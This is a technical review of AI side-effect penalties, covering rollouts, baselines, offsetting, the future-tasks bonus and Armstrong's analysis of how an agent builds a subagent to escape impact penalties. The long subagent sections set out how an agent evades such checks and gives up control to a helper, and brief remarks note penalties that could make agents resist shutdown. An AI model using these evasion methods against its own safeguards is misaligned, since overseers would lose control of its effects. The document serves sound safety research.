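| V, starting from the baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The baseline has a rollout value of 1. The actual state has a rollout value of (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ²), which equals 1 − γ³. The difference is γ³, or about 0.97 with γ = 0.99, whereas the comparison without rollouts gave zero. One step later, the vase is falling in both the baseline and the actual state, so their rollouts are the same again. The agent therefore receives almost the full penalty for a broken vase once, when it lets go.

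The belt works the same way if V stands for whether the agent can still reach a state with an intact vase. If the vase would break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the difference is γ², or about 0.98. This further discourages offsetting, because the penalty for putting a rescued vase back on the belt is now almost as large as the penalty for breaking it by hand.

Delaying a harm still reduces the penalty for it. If the vase takes n steps to break, the difference is γⁿ, which falls to 0.37 for a delay of 100 steps and to less than 0.01 for 500. An agent that can choose when a harm happens would therefore delay it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli simulate a fixed number of steps and compare the two worlds only at the end. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens later, so a harm timed for one step after the simulation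 ends would incur no penalty.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Rollouts treat whatever follows from inaction as the normal course of events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee.

The rollout formula puts the penalty slightly above zero. Suppose the crash would come three steps after the agent stopped steering, and let V be 1 while there is coffee in the cup. In a parked car, a spill lowers the rollout value from 1 to 0. On the winding road, the coffee stays in the cup for only three steps of the baseline rollout, so the rollout value is 1 − γ³, or about 0.03. The penalty for a spill on the road is therefore about 3% of the penalty in a parked car. A measure that also penalizes gains would give the agent a large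 penalty for steering, because every turn of the wheel prevents a crash that happens in the baseline.

Lindner and colleagues extend the point to every task that needs continuous control. Going back to the inaction baseline may not help, because an agent might take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. They think designers have to solve this problem before using impact penalties for such tasks.

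A better default would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues find it hard to define such a default without tailoring it to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, though this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. Turner has raised the idea of training a deliberately simple policy to replace inaction as the baseline, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens.

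Rollouts can also overstate harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps but, in the simulation, can't act afterwards to prepare its landing. The penalty therefore includes a fall that would never happen. They recommend simulating something other than inaction after the action, such as the agent's current policy.

### The door left open

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a harm that rollouts predict correctly but give the agent no reason to prevent. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

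When the agent opens the door, the vase ends up broken in the rollout from the actual state but intact in the rollout from the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty c for the predicted breakage. Once the agent is outside, the door is already open in the baseline and the agent does nothing about it, so the vase breaks there too.

| Agent's choice once outside | Penalty for opening | Penalty for the next step | Total |
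|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | c | 0 | c |
| Close it (measure penalizes losses only) | c | 0 | c |
| Close it (measure penalizes losses and gains) | c | about c | about 2c |

With a measure that penalizes only losses, closing the door saves the vase but doesn't lower the penalty, and it delays the trip by a step. With a measure that also penalizes gains, the agent gets a second penalty for saving the vase. Krakovna probably had this in mind when she said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the agent with one that never left home, so a broken vase would be penalized at every later step, and the agent closes the door.

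*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. (Vika is the name that Krakovna uses on the forum LessWrong.) An agent has to drive along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian who is crossing. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default, so stopping would save her life but would not remove the first penalty, and would probably incur a further one.

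Simulating the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues recommend, would help only partly. An agent that planned to close the door would incur no penalty for opening it, so planning to close it would score better than planning to leave it open. But if the agent reconsidered its plan once outside, the penalty for opening the door would already be in the past, and closing it would again earn nothing. Armstrong commented under the post that the example shows that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

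### Penalising delayed effects or avoiding offsetting

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the effect being offset is part of the task's objective. The agent opened the door only to get out, so people want it to undo the consequences. It took the vase off the belt because somebody wanted the vase whole, so people want that effect to last.

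None of the three baselines gets both cases right and also leaves a customer's sushi alone, at least with most measures:

| Baseline | Closes the door | Leaves the vase off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | yes | no |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | no | yes | yes |

Undiscounted, losses-only RR with the inaction baseline is an exception. Agents trained with that penalty left the vase off the belt and the sushi on it. In theory, they would also close the door to keep a vase from breaking, because a broken vase is a permanent loss. But they would not close it just to keep the house warm, because this penalty ignores reversible effects.

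In the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty on reversible effects has to use the stepwise baseline. The door example changed Krakovna's mind. In her post, she describes a trade-off: the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because each effect becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent has caused it, but for the same reason the agent has no incentive to stop a delayed harm already set in motion.

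#### Leaving it to the task reward

Krakovna prefers to go back to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and use the task reward to protect the purpose of the task, for example by rewarding the agent for every step that the vase stays intact. On AXRP she described this as a division of labour, in which the reward function specifies what to do and the impact measure specifies what not to do. The original reward had already caused trouble in her first version of the Vase environment, where the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back on the belt.

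Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore the harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state, and the agent accumulates reward along the way. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that designers could write such a reward for ambitious tasks. People who recover from cancer go on to do countless things, and a reward for the cure would have to cover all of them to stop the agent from undoing any of them. Krakovna agreed that this would be difficult and said she wasn't sure it could be done.

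Her post also offers an alternative for tasks that give rewards only occasionally. The designer keeps the inaction baseline but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the belt example, the baseline restarts when the vase is safe, so the agent can't lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. In the errand example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so while it is on the doorstep, the baseline still contains a closed door and an intact vase. The penalty works as intended in both cases, provided the designer adds rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. But if the agent received a small reward for each step towards the store, the baseline would restart at every step, which would make it the stepwise baseline again.

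The inaction baseline also violates the Markov property, because it depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume this property, which requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Krakovna suggests picking one baseline state at random from the simulated stretch of inaction, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. The second option requires a model of everything the agent might do, while ordinary rollouts require only a model of what happens when it does nothing.

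#### Whether a baseline can do without the task's purpose

Suppose two robots are in identical houses. One has to fetch something from the store, and the other has to air the house by opening the front door. Both open the door. Closing it afterwards would reverse a side effect of the first robot's errand but undo the second robot's task. The states, the actions and the wind are the same in both houses, so a baseline calculated from those alone gives both robots the same penalty for closing the door, which must be wrong for one of them.

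Restarting the baseline at each reward avoids this problem by using the reward as a clue to the purpose, but the clue isn't always enough. The second robot receives its reward when the door opens, so the restarted baseline includes the fresh air, the wind and the vase that is about to fall. The owner wants the air but not the broken vase. A rollout at the restart would penalize the robot for the vase, but the robot would have no reason to move it.

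Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the environment instead, which shows which events cause which others. If the designer has such a graph, the baseline could protect whatever follows from reaching the goal and allow the agent to undo everything else. This handles both of Krakovna's examples. The vase on the belt survives because the agent completed its task, so that effect is protected. The vase in the house would break because of a step along the way, so the agent may prevent it. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without a distinct goal state.

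Krakovna and Filan discussed a harder case on AXRP, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and people want the agent to clean up the resulting pollution. The pollution follows from the finished plant just as the electricity does, so the causal rule would protect both. Krakovna thought that telling them apart might require information about human preferences. She said she had no good answer about which baseline is right.

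The comments under her post are about how much of this information an impact penalty needs and which part of the penalty should contain it. Armstrong argued that the red-light example requires some understanding of what the objects are, because it is bad if a pedestrian dies but fine if a pigeon on the road flies away. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each one matters. RR and AU would penalize the collision more because it eliminates more options.

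Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that counting lost options could capture how people value a human, a cat and a pigeon. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some knowledge of what people value, but she thought agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner also expected that agents would need this knowledge to avoid side effects fully. He added that AUP can miss effects far from the agent, since a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet doesn't change what the agent can achieve.

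The commenter adamShimi asked why the baseline shouldn't reflect what ought to happen. Krakovna answered that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, and that specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each environment. adamShimi then suggested comparing each possible outcome with the current state, since a death is a bigger change than a car braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would make agents resist shutdown, because a running agent would count being switched off as an enormous change.

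### Rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks possible

The paper with the door example proposes a method of its own, which starts from the question of why side effects matter. Krakovna and colleagues answer that people will want other things done in the same place later. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Since the designer doesn't know which tasks will come next, the agent earns a bonus for keeping many possible tasks achievable:

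bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each possible later task i is to reach one particular state, and the paper gives every such task the same probability, F(i). Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of task i's target state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that it ends at each step.

On its own, this bonus leads to interference. For example, the agent would take food away from a person about to eat it, to keep later tasks possible. The smallest example in the paper has two states. Doing nothing moves the world permanently from state 0 to state 1, and another action keeps it in state 0. The agent keeps it there whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1), where F(s) is the probability that state s is the goal of a later task. With γ = 0.99, it does so whenever state 0 is more than a hundredth as likely as state 1 to be that goal.

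To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then pursue the later goal, and the real agent gets its bonus only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value becomes the expectation of γ^max(N, N′). Once a person has eaten the sushi, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

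In a deterministic world, this value can be rewritten as

min(γ^N, γ^N′) = γ^N′ − max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0)

The real agent can't influence γ^N′, and the term after the minus sign is the discounted version of RR that penalizes only losses, computed for one state. The bonus therefore creates the same incentives as that version of RR with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as any reason to depart from the default policy when there is no task to do, and they prove that the method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world.

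When chance affects the outcome, the baseline has to match what would have happened on this particular occasion, not an average. Suppose a person walks in 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop them in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. A simulation can find the right baseline by replaying the same random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone could find it in the real world.

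#### What the method does to offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to run the reference agent. In the initial mode, which they recommend, the reference agent has done nothing since the start of the episode. It is still at home with an intact vase when the real agent opens the door, so the real agent has a reason to close the door. In the stepwise mode, the reference agent branches off at the last action and the door stays open.

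The initial mode also brings back offsetting on the conveyor belt, because discounted, losses-only RR with the inaction baseline was one of the penalties that led trained agents to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they again rely on the task reward to address it.

Their experiments test side effects and interference, but neither kind of offsetting. The Vase world here has a vase on the shortest path to the goal and no conveyor belt. In the Soko-coin worlds, the agent has to collect two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. "Exact" agents fully calculated the values of ten sampled later tasks at a time, while "network" agents estimated the values with a small neural network.

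| Agent | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks, no reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
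| Later tasks, reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reference agent removes the interference without adding any side effects. The network makes the method feasible for three boxes, but still leaves about one in three of them stuck. The researchers set β to the highest value at which an exact agent still earned its full task reward, or a network agent earned at least 90% of it. This rule needs no hidden safety score, so a designer could also follow it outside a test world.

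Larger worlds will be harder to handle. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists requirements for real-world use, including that a method must work in chaotic environments that the agent can only partly observe. The future-tasks method requires working out what state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, which is difficult when the agent can't see all of the actual state.

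### Penalising only the final distance

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, propose penalties based on a distance between states, and prove that the size of the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The simplest way to get this property is to penalize each change in the distance from the baseline. If Dₜ is that distance at step t, the agent loses Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ at each step, and gets points back when it moves closer. Over T steps, the penalties add up to

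(D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (D_T − D_T₋₁) = D_T − D₀

Every distance between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent starts at the baseline, so D₀ is zero and only D_T remains. If later points are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the intermediate distances still cancel when the penalty at each step is γ · Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ, and the total is γ^T · D_T − D₀.

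Undoing an effect now cancels its whole penalty. Suppose an open door adds 1 to the distance and a broken vase adds 5. If the agent opens the door and closes it behind itself, the penalty of 1 for opening it is cancelled. If it leaves the door open, it is penalized 1, and then another 5 when the wind knocks over the vase. Under the stepwise baseline, closing the door didn't cancel the penalty for opening it, so the agent left it open.

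The agent also gets the refund when it undoes something it was meant to do. Turner and colleagues' factory robot would get its whole penalty back for taking its car apart. With an inaction baseline, the agent on the conveyor belt ends up 1.2 points worse off if it leaves the vase safe (again with a β of 3 and a deviation of 0.4), and it gets those points back if it returns the vase in time for it to break. This incentive is much weaker than the 19.2 points the agent could gain when the penalty applied at every step, and a small penalty for moving would outweigh it, but it grows with β. Measuring the distance from the starting state would remove the incentive but lead the agent to interfere with the sushi.

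Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds while letting agents complete their tasks. The penalties also work directly with learning algorithms that have no model of the environment. However, a total that depends only on the final state misses harm that is over by then. A robot could lock someone in a room all afternoon and let them out just before the end, and if the measure detected no lasting trace, the penalty would be zero. Such a total also misses harm that has yet to happen. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise on its last step, the vase is whole and in the air in the final state, so the designer would still need a rollout from that state to penalize the breakage.

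## Building another agent when each action is compared with doing nothing

An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues list this as an advantage in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). But the agent could build a machine to finish its task, then do nothing while the machine works. Stuart Armstrong worked out how an agent could do this in a series of LessWrong posts in early 2020, which he combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

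### Two buttons and some spare parts

Armstrong's agent is a robot in a grid world. Each turn, it can move one square horizontally or vertically, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Its task reward is 1 the first time any robot moves onto a blue button in the east and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets the reward even if another robot presses the button. A short corridor leads to the button in about nine turns, and a winding one takes 28. A one-way door just west of the button lets robots through to the east but not back.

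The penalty is based on a red button eight turns from the agent's starting square. The only auxiliary reward, R, is 1 the first time any robot moves onto the button. With no other robot around, the agent collects R fastest by walking straight there, so its attainable utility is γ^d, where d is the number of turns the walk takes. At the start, this is γ⁸, or 0.923 with γ = 0.99. The button has no function of its own, but Armstrong suggests that readers who want a reason to keep robots away from it can imagine that a robot lingering nearby has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

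The agent maximizes its task reward minus ω times the penalty. If the penalty counts both losses and gains, as AUP's does, the agent has good reason not to press the blue button itself. Each step towards or away from the red button adds a small penalty. Going through the door adds a much larger one, because the agent can't get back to the red button afterwards and its attainable utility drops to zero. The door is at most about 16 turns from the red button by the short route, so the drop is at least 0.85 or so, nearly as large as the task reward. With ω = 2, the agent would do better to stay where it is.

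But three loose parts lie to the agent's west. Together they make another robot with the same abilities, the subagent.

### Legs last

The agent assembles the subagent in the square to its south, in an order that never changes how soon it could collect R.

The agent first builds the subagent's body without legs. The body can't move, so it can't press the red button for the agent. The agent hasn't moved either, so it is still eight turns from the button, as it would be if it had done nothing. Next, it installs a program that makes the subagent do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. The subagent still has no legs, so the button is still eight turns away. Finally, the agent attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.

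The two-turn wait matters because a square next to the agent can be one or two moves closer to the red button. A subagent that set off from there at once might arrive in six turns. The agent's attainable utility would then rise to γ⁶, or 0.941, and the agent would incur a penalty. The wait removes this head start. If the agent decided to pursue R, its best plan would still be to walk to the button itself, and the idle subagent couldn't interfere in time.

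| Stage | Soonest the subagent could press the red button | Soonest the agent could | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts on the floor | never | 8 turns | 0.923 |
| Body assembled, no legs | never | 8 turns | 0.923 |
| Program installed, no legs | never | 8 turns | 0.923 |
| Legs attached, subagent on | 8 turns or more | 8 turns | 0.923 |

This works wherever the red button is, as long as the agent doesn't assemble the subagent on top of it. If the subagent could move before its program was fixed, the agent could still program it to go straight to the red button, so it would be a tool for collecting R. Armstrong advises installing the program as early as possible and making it hard to change.

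From then on, the agent does nothing. The baseline branches off from a world where the subagent is already running, so it matches the actual state every turn. The agent's attainable utility may still change a great deal. If the subagent presses the red button, nobody can ever collect R again, and the attainable utility falls to zero in both the actual state and the baseline. The subagent can therefore walk to the blue button, pass through the door and earn the agent its reward without any penalty.

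*Appendix* gives Armstrong's original example, in which more is at stake. The blue button is at the end of a very long corridor lined with alcoves, and a robot that reaches the glowing square in an alcove can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, and R is worth Ω points. An agent k turns from the nearest teleporter therefore has an attainable utility of Ωγ^(k+1), and stepping from two turns away to one raises it by Ω(γ² − γ³). With Ω = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, that is 9.8 points, while the blue button earns only 1. So the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two turns from the nearest teleporter, as the designer hoped it would.

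If the agent is given some parts, it builds a subagent beside itself and stops. The subagent steps into an alcove and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. The agent prefers this plan whenever walking would take more than three turns longer than building. The plan gives a robot the power to teleport, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

### Why the choice of measure makes no difference

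Armstrong at first listed twenty billion questions as an impact measure that gives an agent no reason to build a subagent, because it counts changes in the world no matter who causes them. Krakovna pointed out that the baseline also matters. Armstrong agreed, and in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* he concludes that under the stepwise inaction baseline, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure, including twenty billion questions.

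Every such measure is a distance d(s; s′) between the actual state s and the baseline state s′. If the agent's last action was to do nothing, then s′, the state that follows from doing nothing, is s itself, so the distance is zero whatever d measures. The subagent could change the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness at the South Pole without the agent incurring a penalty. Naiff and Goel write that a non-indexical measure gives the same result whether or not the agent creates a subagent, which is true of the inaction baseline but not of this one.

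In a world with chance events, two separately simulated states can differ even though the agent did nothing. Armstrong notes that the penalty then partly measures how random the environment is. The twenty billion questions penalty compares probabilities instead of single outcomes, so it would still be zero for an idle agent.

### What the construction takes for granted

The result holds only if the agent can always do nothing. Armstrong therefore treats the finished subagent as having only one restriction, which is that it must not force the agent to act. If the agent couldn't stand still in the teleporter world, he expects it would pace back and forth instead.

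A bigger assumption is that the agent can build the subagent without a measurable change. Under twenty billion questions, the measured change is small until the subagent starts to alter the world. RR doesn't penalize the construction either, provided its states leave out details of the agent and its subagents. Attainable utility is the hardest measure to evade this way, because a helper usually makes an agent more powerful. Armstrong rates building a subagent as possible under the other two measures and "probably" possible under attainable utility.

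He supports this with a general construction in which the agent builds the subagent in a single action. On the next turn, the subagent checks what the agent is doing. If the agent has started to pursue an auxiliary reward R, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise it gets on with the task. Qᵢ(s, a), the quantity in the AUP formula, assumes that the agent pursues auxiliary reward i after taking action a. In that calculation the subagent always dismantles itself, so

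Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, no-op)

for every i, and the penalty for building is zero. Self-destruction isn't essential. The subagent could also help or hinder the agent by exactly the amount that keeps Qᵢ the same. A commenter suggested that the trick works because the agent considers changing its own goals but can treat the subagent as a known quantity, programmed to respond suitably to each such change. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

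Another comment raised a possible circularity. The subagent's behaviour depends on whether the agent is pursuing R in the best way, but the best way to pursue R depends on what the subagent will do. Armstrong replied that the agent can predict the subagent because it wrote the subagent's program, and that the agent could also let the subagent read its mind. The commenter objected that mind-reading violates the formal theory's standard assumption of a strict boundary between an agent and its environment. Armstrong then offered a version without mind-reading, in which the subagent gets out of the way if the agent starts moving. Walking to the red button is then clearly the best way to collect R, so the circularity disappears.

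Building the subagent would be harder in practice than treating it as a single action suggests, because a real agent would need many steps and each could change what the agent can achieve. The construction might also use up materials, and the subagent would have to compensate for that. Armstrong says this part of his argument is the most open to criticism. He reasons that the agent can build the subagent in some situations, that nobody has shown this to be impossible in general, and that a superintelligent agent should therefore manage it in most situations. This argument is weak, though the construction doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile.

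Flo, who summarised Armstrong's original example for the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a more specific difficulty. An agent's attainable utility already includes what it could achieve by building machines from its spare parts. If a simple machine devoted to one auxiliary reward is easier to build than a general-purpose one, then using the parts for a general-purpose subagent could greatly reduce attainable utility for every auxiliary reward. This difficulty doesn't arise in the gridworld, because the agent can walk to the red button faster than it can build anything to send there, but it could well arise in a factory. Armstrong replied to a different part of Flo's comment.

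The agent also has to be able to commit the subagent to a program and then give up control. Naiff and Goel stress that if the agent still controls the subagent when it begins to act, the subagent's actions are effectively the agent's own. A commenter on the original example accepted the construction but wanted it stated openly that Armstrong had enlarged the agent's set of actions to include writing programs that react to past events. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that an agent would give up control at all. It predicts that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility will lead it to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. This is only an expectation, and the paper describes the complexity of models with many agents as an obstacle to progress.

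### A subagent that recognises the simulation

One reader of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought that Armstrong had criticized too weak a version of the stepwise baseline, one without inaction rollouts. That version misses any delayed effect, whether or not a subagent is involved. Adding the rollouts should reveal the subagent's later actions.

Armstrong's answer, in *(In)action rollouts*, starts from the fact that the simulated agent need not do nothing. The designer can have it follow any policy, which he calls π₀. Suppose that under π₀ the robot paces up and down. When the agent builds the subagent, the designer compares two futures: in one the agent builds it and then paces, and in the other it does nothing for one turn and then paces. The agent gives the subagent a program with two rules:

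- While the agent follows π₀, keep its ability to collect R the same as it would have been without a subagent.
- As soon as the agent departs from π₀, do anything.

The agent paces in both simulated futures, so the subagent behaves well, attainable utility is the same at every point, and the penalty for building is zero. In reality, the agent stands still on the next turn. The baseline also assumes this, so the actual state and the baseline are identical, as are the rollouts from them, and there is again no penalty. But standing still departs from π₀, so it releases the subagent.

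Armstrong explained to a confused reader that the agent follows π₀ and then pursues R only in the calculation of the penalty. The reader also doubted that a subagent could keep every auxiliary reward at its baseline value unless it did nothing at all. Armstrong replied that the subagent has to balance these values only if it sees the agent follow π₀ and pursue R. If it can't tell at first whether this is happening, it is more restricted, because it has to stay prepared for many different auxiliary rewards. The illustrated post gives worked examples.

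#### When the simulated agent also does nothing

The trick fails if π₀ means doing nothing, as in the rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues. The agent then stands still both in the simulation and in reality, so the subagent can't tell the two apart. A subagent that would misbehave in reality therefore also misbehaves in the simulation, and the agent incurs the penalty when it builds the subagent.

For example, suppose the agent finishes building the subagent, which presses the red button ten turns later. In the baseline rollout, the agent's attainable utility stays at 0.923. In the rollout with the subagent, it rises slightly as the subagent approaches the button, then falls permanently to zero when the subagent presses it. With γ = 0.99, the rollout values are about 0.92 and 0.10, so the penalty for building the subagent is about 0.82 times ω, compared with zero without rollouts.

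Armstrong at first thought that the agent could get round this with a signal, such as spinning on the spot, to release the subagent. The commenter Gurkenglas found the flaw. On the turn when the agent spins, the designer compares a future in which it spins and then waits with one in which it only waits. The subagent is released only in the first, so the agent incurs a penalty for spinning. Armstrong corrected the post and credited Gurkenglas in a footnote.

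He concluded from the corrected version that the designer should use the same policy for the baseline action and the rollouts. If both used pacing, an agent that stood still to release the subagent would be penalized for whatever the subagent did next. This matters for the repairs proposed for the car on the winding road, because a designer who replaced inaction with a safer default only in the rollouts would give a subagent a way to recognise the simulation.

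Armstrong says that rollouts of the agent's actual policy also close the gap, because the agent does nothing once it has built the subagent. That seems to hold only if the simulated agent also does nothing in the baseline rollout. An agent whose policy is to build a subagent whenever it lacks one would build it there too, one turn later. Both futures would then contain a subagent, and the difference between them could be small.

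With inaction in both places, the comparison works like an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. One commenter objected that the stepwise baseline is different because it branches off again at every turn. Armstrong replied that the two are the same here because the agent does nothing after building the subagent. Under this comparison, the subagent has to avoid pressing the red button, but in the teleporter world it can still gain the power to teleport.

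#### Choosing auxiliary rewards that a subagent would trigger

The reader who had raised rollouts thought the remaining problem was limited. The agent can avoid the penalty only if its subagent never achieves an auxiliary reward, so a designer could choose auxiliary rewards that any subagent would achieve. One example is a reward for reaching any state other than the one the world was in before the agent built the subagent. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in that state, but any active subagent soon changes it.

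Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects nobody will ever find. The reader answered that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state and can treat all other states alike. The reader seems to be right about this, at least in a world as static as the gridworld.

Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an intelligent subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary rewards more precisely than the agent could by acting directly. Building one might therefore carry a lower penalty than any safe way of doing the task. The suggested reward wouldn't change this, because the agent also leaves the starting state whenever it does something useful itself.

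The reader agreed that the penalty has to be compared with the alternatives, but maintained that with inaction rollouts the penalty would reflect any impact the subagent actually had. The reader also pointed out another incentive to build a subagent on the winding road, where the agent can incur a penalty each time it turns the wheel. The agent could avoid these repeated penalties by building a driver and then sitting still. It would have this incentive even if the driver did nothing objectionable.

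## Building another agent when the whole episode is compared with doing nothing

The inaction baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, so it contains no subagent. Anything a subagent changes therefore counts as a difference for as long as the change lasts, and the agent that built it can't bring its penalty to zero by doing nothing afterward. Krakovna expected this to stop subagents from evading the attainable utility penalty, as it does for relative reachability. Armstrong's analysis supports her only for penalties on lost ability. A subagent can still evade most of a penalty on gained ability.

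*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* returns to the gridworld in which a blue button earns the task reward and a red button defines the penalty. Nothing moves there unless a robot moves it, so the baseline, in which the agent has done nothing, is always the starting state. The agent starts eight turns from the red button, so its attainable utility in the baseline is always γ⁸. The figures below use an illustrative γ of 0.9, which separates short distances from long ones more clearly than 0.99 does and makes γ⁸ about 0.43.

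### When the penalty counts gains in ability

Suppose the designer penalizes only increases in what the agent could achieve:

penalty = max(V(s) − V(s₀), 0)

V(s) is the agent's attainable utility for the red button's reward R in the actual state s, and s₀ is the starting state. As before, the agent loses ω points per unit of penalty.

The agent incurs no penalty while it stays at least eight turns from the red button, but the short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. One square from the red button, the agent's attainable utility would be 0.90 and the penalty for that turn would be 0.47, on top of smaller penalties for the squares leading up to it. If ω is large, the agent takes the winding corridor instead. That route is 28 turns long, so the task reward shrinks to γ²⁸, or 0.05.

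A subagent can use the short corridor for free:

| Situation | Turns the agent needs to reach the red button | Attainable utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on its starting square | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent one square from the red button | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Subagent one square from the red button, agent on its starting square | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |

The calculation of V assumes that the agent pursues R but that the subagent carries on with its program. The subagent needs nine turns to reach the blue button. If the agent spends five turns building it, the reward is γ¹⁴, or 0.23, more than four times what the agent would get by walking. Building a subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

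The agent can assemble the subagent as before without changing V, but the program must now keep the subagent within certain limits. According to *Appendix*, the approach also works with the inaction baseline in the teleporter world, though less cleanly, especially if the world changes by itself. In that case, the baseline value of V also changes, and the subagent has to keep the agent's attainable utility in line with it.

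In this layout, the agent can reach the blue button itself without penalty, because going through the one-way door lowers V and a penalty on gains ignores drops. Armstrong then removes the door. The last stretch of the winding corridor is also less than eight squares from the red button, so the agent can no longer press the blue button itself without some penalty. If it builds a subagent, it can stay at its starting square and incur no penalty. This could therefore be the agent's best option even if the subagent took some effort to build.

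### Why the agent has to give up control

Suppose the subagent is standing just above the red button and obeys spoken orders. The agent could shout "go south", and the subagent would be on the button one turn later. The agent's attainable utility is then 0.90 and its penalty 0.47, the same as if it were standing there itself. So an obedient subagent would have to take the winding corridor too. To get any benefit from the short corridor, the agent has to build a subagent that would ignore the order.

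The penalty could also include the subagent's abilities, since the subagent could step south and the agent could have programmed it to. The designer would first have to specify which objects count as subagents, and then which alternative actions each of them has. Armstrong points out that the subagent in the corridor needs no intelligence, since it only has to go straight ahead. It could even be a boulder. It is hard to say what "suppose it went south instead" would mean for a boulder rolling past the red button, because its momentum and the laws of physics determine where it goes. The same difficulty applies to a programmed subagent, because its program determines where it goes and runs on hardware that obeys the same laws.

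A designer could distinguish a robot from a boulder by saying that the robot has legs that can turn, but the agent could then build a robot that can't turn. The agent can get around any definition in this way, because it chooses what to build after the designer has chosen the definition, and can look for a machine that does the job and falls just outside it.

### What the subagent still may not do

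The agent can still incur a penalty under the inaction baseline if the subagent changes how much R the agent can attain. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. Once a subagent is heading for the button, the agent can best collect R by waiting. Its attainable utility climbs from γ⁷, or 0.48, to 1 as the subagent gets closer, so the agent incurs a growing penalty without moving. It would do better to send the subagent the long way round. On that route, the subagent can come close to the red button without raising V, because it isn't going to step on it. The agent would incur a penalty if it walked the same route itself.

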